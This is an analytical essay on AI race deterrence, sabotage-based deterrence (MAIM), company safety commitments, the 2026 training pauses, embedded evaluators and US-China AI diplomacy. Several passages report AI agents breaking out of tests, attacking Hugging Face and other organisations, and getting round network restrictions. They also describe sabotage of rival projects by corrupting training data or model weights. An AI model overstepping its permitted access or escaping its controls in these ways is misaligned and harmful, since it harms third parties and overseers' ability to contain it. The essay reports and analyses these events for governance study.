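As the danger of a race rises, an agreement becomes more valuable, but the threat that supports it weakens. Once the danger exceeds about 53%, a government would rather let its rival advance alone than join the race. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a game of chicken, in which the side that commits first expects the other to give way. A violator might even benefit from telling everyone how dangerous a race would be.

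If governments think one country advancing alone is as dangerous as two, they see no added danger in restarting, so their threat to restart remains credible until the risk reaches 70%. The threat loses the most credibility when governments believe a second racer would greatly increase the danger, for example because the violator would then drop its safety precautions.

A government that discovered a betrayal might restart AI development out of anger or under pressure from voters rather than by calculation, and a rival that expected this would be more cautious. The threat to restart also needs preparation. The United States could test a missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty because it had already done the research. A country whose AI researchers had moved to other work could not restart so quickly.

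### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears a race could stop the violator instead of racing against it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) on this idea. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate other states through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

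Sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn about the project. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage its training data or model weights so that the finished model performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies would come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against other targets. An "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, is the activity most likely to provoke this, because even a tenfold speed-up in research would fit ten years of progress into one.

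Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because data centres are easy to damage. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and they expect states to break any treaty that lacks the threat of force.

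Iklé's objection to restoration applies here too. As Hendrycks and Adam Khoja report in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well try. Extending Gan's numbers, a violator that returns to the pause after its project is sabotaged gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.9 if it has already paid the full cost of development. Deterring it would take a 54% chance of timely sabotage, compared with 32% if the response is a restart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make a determined rival spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and that the rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

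A state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about, and poor information could lead it to attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and that states could increase both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

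Whether states can respond to a violation in time depends on how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if necessary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the limit must be set at a level of progress that others can both detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence.

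Choosing that level is difficult. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear line because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. AI research becomes automated gradually, and a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. That example is only partly reassuring, because most governments already regard crippling a power grid as an attack, but few yet see training a model that way.

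The gravest objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a case in which the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are his judgements, but someone could find each step likely and still doubt that all three would happen. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more dismissive and treats the proposal as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

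Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and inspectors lost access because of the strikes. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could likewise end inspectors' access under an AI agreement, while risking far worse retaliation.

### Whether sabotage needs a regime

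Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states understand their situation. But the measures they recommend to keep it stable include agreed steps of escalation, inspections, understandings not to fortify data centres, and perhaps joint off-switches. Together these would make up much of an arms control agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this, calling deterrence "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements and saying its more stable forms include verification.

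Verification is necessary because a threat must come with a promise not to attack a government that complies. A government has little reason to hold back if its rival might attack anyway, so it needs a way to show that it is complying. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that without confidence in what rivals are doing, each side would be under pressure to break out first.

A regime could also settle in advance what counts as a violation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do alone, and on which development steps must stop when those signs appear. Agreed signs would leave less room for misunderstanding than a threat that each side interprets for itself. They would also leave more time to respond, because work would stop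 before a dangerous capability appeared.

Some treaty proposals include force as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that members use sanctions and visa bans against countries that continue dangerous development, and disrupt the work if necessary. A coalition led by the United States and China could plausibly do this to a third country. If either of those two violated the agreement, the other would again have to choose between waiting, racing and attacking a nuclear power.

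## What AI companies did under shared commitments

No treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI. Since 2023, however, AI companies have made several sets of shared promises, mostly to governments. Their record of keeping these promises is the closest available evidence of how companies behave under an AI regime.

### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, guarding model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The White House attached no penalties and set up no system for checking compliance.

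Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the relevant staff access its model weights. They looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

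The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. None of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%, and 17% is probably right. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies make no models that produce either.

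A low score may only mean that a company didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a promise changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better, which is the selection problem again. They didn't score any company's conduct before July 2023, so their results can't show how much the promises changed it. They recommend that companies report what they did after making a promise, partly to clarify whether the promise changed anything.

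### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that 16 companies, including Zhipu from China and Mistral from France, made new commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, the British technology secretary said that the companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks sufficiently. Each company would choose its own limits.

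The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and xAI produced a draft. By the end of 2025, 20 companies had made the promise, and METR counted 12 with frameworks, not including Zhipu.

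The rush before the deadline suggests that the promise made some companies publish, or at least publish sooner. It can't have influenced the three that had already published, which were among the most advanced developers. A company that publishes a framework also doesn't have to slow down unless its own tests show that it has reached one of the limits it set.

Companies could also publish safety reports late with little consequence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety report on it for about three weeks. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google, which had called the first release experimental, faced no penalty.

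### The EU code of practice

A law can strengthen voluntary promises. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to everyone who sells such models in the EU.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Meta must still obey the law, but it has to show its compliance another way. None of the leading Chinese developers were among the first signatories.

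Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but they largely define for themselves what is acceptable. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. So for the code's first year, companies were complying with a law that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. That record is too short to show how the threat of a fine would change what companies do.

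### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks in case competitors were less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, then announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic argued that its own model would add little danger if someone else had already created it.

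These exceptions make sense for each company because, in the trust game described earlier, a player should hold back only if it expects others to do the same. But together the exceptions make everyone's safeguards depend on the least careful company. If a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so and allow the developer to invoke its exception. Relaxing its own safeguards also wouldn't punish the rival much, since it would mostly add to a danger that everyone shares.

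Anthropic had gone further than most AI companies by promising to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would lead development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

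Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for controlling AI were falling behind its abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm. Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses" in its headline.

Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge that would hand the lead to a careless rival may be a bad one. But a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead gives rivals little reassurance in a close race, when they most need it. The change also shows how weakly a company's own policy binds it, since Anthropic could rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent.

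### The pauses of 2026

Voluntary pauses had not ended, however. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their most advanced work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Several stoppages followed, including pauses in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

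| Company and date | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
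| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent got round network restrictions on 20 September |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests |

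The August details come from OpenAI's own account (*Path to Astra*), Anthropic's post of 31 August, and reporting by Reuters and Axios. Reports differ on what caused the late September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Each of these decisions came shortly after an incident or an alarming test result, which is the most likely cause. The Seoul promises may have contributed a little, because they committed companies to act on their own danger thresholds, but OpenAI had published the first version of its thresholds five months before Seoul. No government or shared body ordered any of the pauses.

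Commercial interest is harder to rule out. A company whose agents break into other businesses risks losing customers and being sued, so stopping to fix the problem can be in its financial interest. Pausing training also costs money, and OpenAI did not pause for long. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down because OpenAI had. Anthropic's stoppage followed break-ins by its own models. xAI and Google released new models during August and September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These releases are only weak evidence of what the companies were doing internally at the time, because a release reflects months of earlier training. Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did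 not need to slow down together.

In Gan's two-country game, a player never gains by pausing alone, yet these companies did pause alone. The pauses were short compared with a lead of six to nine months over China, though perhaps not compared with American companies' leads over one another. Continuing also looked dangerous to the company itself. A long halt to prevent a danger that had not yet appeared would be a much harder test.

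### Calls to set the pace together

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, because it could do this alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this commitment.

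Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 people at frontier AI companies supported the general idea by signing a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks for the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Singer considers these tools essential because they would let companies prove they were keeping their commitments.

The case for admitting evaluators had grown stronger over the summer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone cannot show. Apollo tests AI models and stands to gain from embedding evaluators in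 companies, but its description of the attack is hard to dispute.

**Anthropic** acted within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

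Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Those with the least, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. A middle group receives more information and can publish without approval.

**OpenAI** announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
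|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps | Six weeks |

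ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that they can see unfinished models, source code and training data when an assessment requires it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, soon criticised those limits, saying that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work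 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because evaluators who may speak only to approved colleagues do not have an employee's access. OpenAI could still close the gap in a later phase.

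Mowshowitz also gives OpenAI credit for acting when nobody was forcing it to. According to ITPro, political pressure forced it to act. OpenAI cited the White House agreement it had signed in September, and California sued the company the same week, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. Transluce had announced its part on 13 November, so OpenAI must have negotiated at least some of the terms before then. Anthropic's example, the White House agreement and the summer's incidents all encouraged OpenAI to act, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

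This episode shows that a precise promise is easier to check. Critics could compare OpenAI's terms with Altman's words within days, whereas Wang's team had to search hundreds of documents to judge the vague promises of 2023. Nobody has yet carried out the rest of Amodei's proposal, an agreed pace, so Anthropic still decides how fast to go, although METR can embarrass it by publishing bad news.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

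Two wider agreements followed Amodei's essay. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee on safety and assessment by outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described as a moral agreement on self-control.

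French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The text, available in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers much more than the accord.

| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | At least six, without the United States or China |
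| AI companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and at least five others |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors or evaluators | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Stopping a model | No agreed trigger | A means of shutting it down, including during training and internal use |
| Sharing information | Mainly between a company and its auditor | Warnings of serious incidents and publication of non-sensitive test results |
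| Legal penalties | None | None |

The Canadian and Dutch governments gave different lists of who signed the Paris call. Canada's list names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three extra countries took part in the talks, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that only the other six signed. The Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories, though the call is open to new members and some could have joined late.

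*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the talks. Neither list of signatories includes xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both agreements.

Critics of the Paris call mostly attack its lack of enforcement. CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa did not object to its promises but thought it would fail without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how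 well it can work without the two leading countries.

Google and Meta may have signed in Washington and not in Paris because the American government has more power over them. It can restrict their exports, investigate them or give them contracts. The accord also requires less, since a company can hire an auditor without having to share test results with competitors or warn foreign governments about incidents.

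The Paris call's most demanding requirement for developers is a promise that they can shut down a model during training and internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI had halted work on their own models that summer, before anyone asked them to sign. Google, Meta and xAI had announced no comparable halt to training, and they could continue without making the promise.

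## What governments did in AI institutions

The governments that collected these promises from companies have also made promises to one another. Since 2023 they have set up or joined five main kinds of AI institution.

| Body | Members | What members must do | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Any government that signs the closing statement | Nothing binding | Nobody | Criticism | Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027 |
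| International network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States | Share testing methods and join tests if they choose | Nobody | None | Working under a new name |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | Protect human rights and democracy when they use or regulate AI | Each member's own oversight body, with reports to the others | No set penalty | Not in force at the end of 2025; it needs five ratifications |
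| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Nothing binding | Nobody | None | Panel appointed in February 2026; first dialogue scheduled for July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | No known limits on development | Nobody, as far as is known | None known | Launched in July 2026 |

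The Council of Europe's convention contains the clearest legal duties, but a government could race to build a more powerful model without breaching them. Members may exempt work that protects their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use.

The UN bodies deal only with civilian AI, and the panel may summarise research but not prescribe policy. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two.

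China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, reports that the body opened in Shanghai a year later with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly poorer countries. The body's slogan is "AI for All", and it aims to stop Western companies from monopolising the technology. Achieving that aim would spread AI more widely without slowing its development.

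### Whether joining changed the pace

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in November 2023, acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Neither then adopted a policy of slowing development. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next day he hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. None of this broke the declaration, which set no rules about training runs or data centres.

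At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security.

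Signatories and non-signatories were both expanding AI, so signing does not appear to have made governments more cautious. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and the EU, which also signed, announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Britain, which did not sign, had promised a month earlier to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. The signatories' expansion is unsurprising because the statement contained no request to slow down.

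The United States signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States has since asked the G20 not to govern AI either, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). VOA reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington, he said he would keep pushing for data centres at home and would not let American companies build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already rejected a slowdown in September.

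The summits had a clearer effect on testing. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, other governments followed, and the network of institutes first met a year later. China presented a counterpart, an association of research groups, at the Paris summit. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Britain already had a taskforce doing similar work. The network still exists. According to the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories of the Paris declaration of 9 November (the Paris call) recognised that the network can help make testing methods and results easier to compare between countries.

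Government testing has changed some company decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An intruder who combined the flaws with another attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. Anthropic reported that the British and American institutes had found such a general way around its safeguards that the company redesigned part of them.

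These tests made products safer but did not slow development of the next model. They also depended on agreements between individual institutes and companies, which could have existed without an international network. The American institute has also used tests in the rivalry with China. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance.

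The main shared report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. The report therefore probably influenced European rules, though it is hard to say how much. It had less influence in the United States, which Bengio told *Time* had declined to back the 2026 edition.

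### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American export restrictions, and no second round followed under Biden. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

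Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The US side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also announced a channel for communicating about incidents, but the White House did not say what would count as one. Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, thought these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries could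 support.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a slightly broader plan. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An agreement to limit dangerous models would require the two governments to agree on which models are dangerous, and shared testing methods could eventually help them do that.

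Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which was leading the talks with Beijing, was therefore also tightening the controls Beijing most wanted to stop.

### What Shenzhen produced

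Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and met Xi the next day. The two sides then gave several different accounts of what they had agreed about AI.

| Date | Source of the account | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Chinese government | Both sides will cooperate more, and Xi wants AI to stay under human control |
| 19 November | Trump, as reported by Fox News | Both leaders want regulations |
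| 20 November | Bessent, on CNBC | No major military operation should start without a human involved |
| 20 November | Trump, at the White House | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" |

Only the Chinese government published an official summary immediately after the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not yet released its own. The Chinese summary promised an action plan for the wider relationship but did not mention limits on military AI. According to VOA, no other written statement from the talks mentioned them either.

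The military pledge is therefore an oral understanding that only one side has described in detail. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with inspectors, because a weapon may look the same from outside whether or not a person approved its use.

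Keeping the pledge might not require either country to change its plans, because neither is known to want AI to start a major operation alone. A stricter version could matter more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and a rule that made commanders review each decision would slow them down.

Trump's "joint guardrails" with China are even vaguer. KJZZ reports that nobody gave details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement could be consistent with his opposition to international regulation, since he may accept rules he makes with Xi but not rules made by an international body.

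Shenzhen produced one reported principle about military AI and a promise of further talks. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced a November session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

### What an incident channel can do

An incident channel could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche as saying that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not deliberate. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data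 portal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a warning might help. Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American power company, and American officials would normally assume a 20% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They expect Beijing to warn them before they discover it in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, because a warning would help the victim defend itself. If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls to

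(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3%.

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%.

A channel can make silence more alarming. A denial after the victim has discovered the break-in would be less reassuring than an early warning, because an attacker would also deny responsibility.

A government may also be silent in good faith, because it cannot report an accident that its own companies have not noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its report on the incident. The domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo recommends are therefore important, because without them the channel could go unused for a week during a real accident.

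The two governments also have to agree on when to use the channel. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country could trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks an incident that affects the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Before Shenzhen, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

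A working hotline between governments is useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Officials who treat communication as a favour may withdraw it when relations are worst, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

A channel also does not directly limit development. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but their arms race continued. A government could likewise report every AI incident promptly and still train larger models as fast as it could. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

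The indirect effects could strengthen or weaken restraint. After reports of serious accidents, both governments might conclude that advancing alone is more dangerous than they had thought, which makes restraint more attractive in Gan's game. But a report that an agent had broken into a well-defended network would also reveal how capable the agent was, and a close rival might respond by speeding up.

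### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 and now has 26 signatories.

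India, the US and eight other countries agreed in a non-binding declaration to reduce excessive dependence on outside suppliers and to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared task. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists planned working groups on policies that encourage innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, security hubs, and the security of AI itself. None of the groups has the stated task of limiting AI development.

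Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control the most advanced chip factories and lithography machines, were not among the ten. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, expected the Netherlands to sign a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

Ten days later, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The Standard compares Pax Silica and China's new organisation to NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and warns of a "Silicon Curtain".

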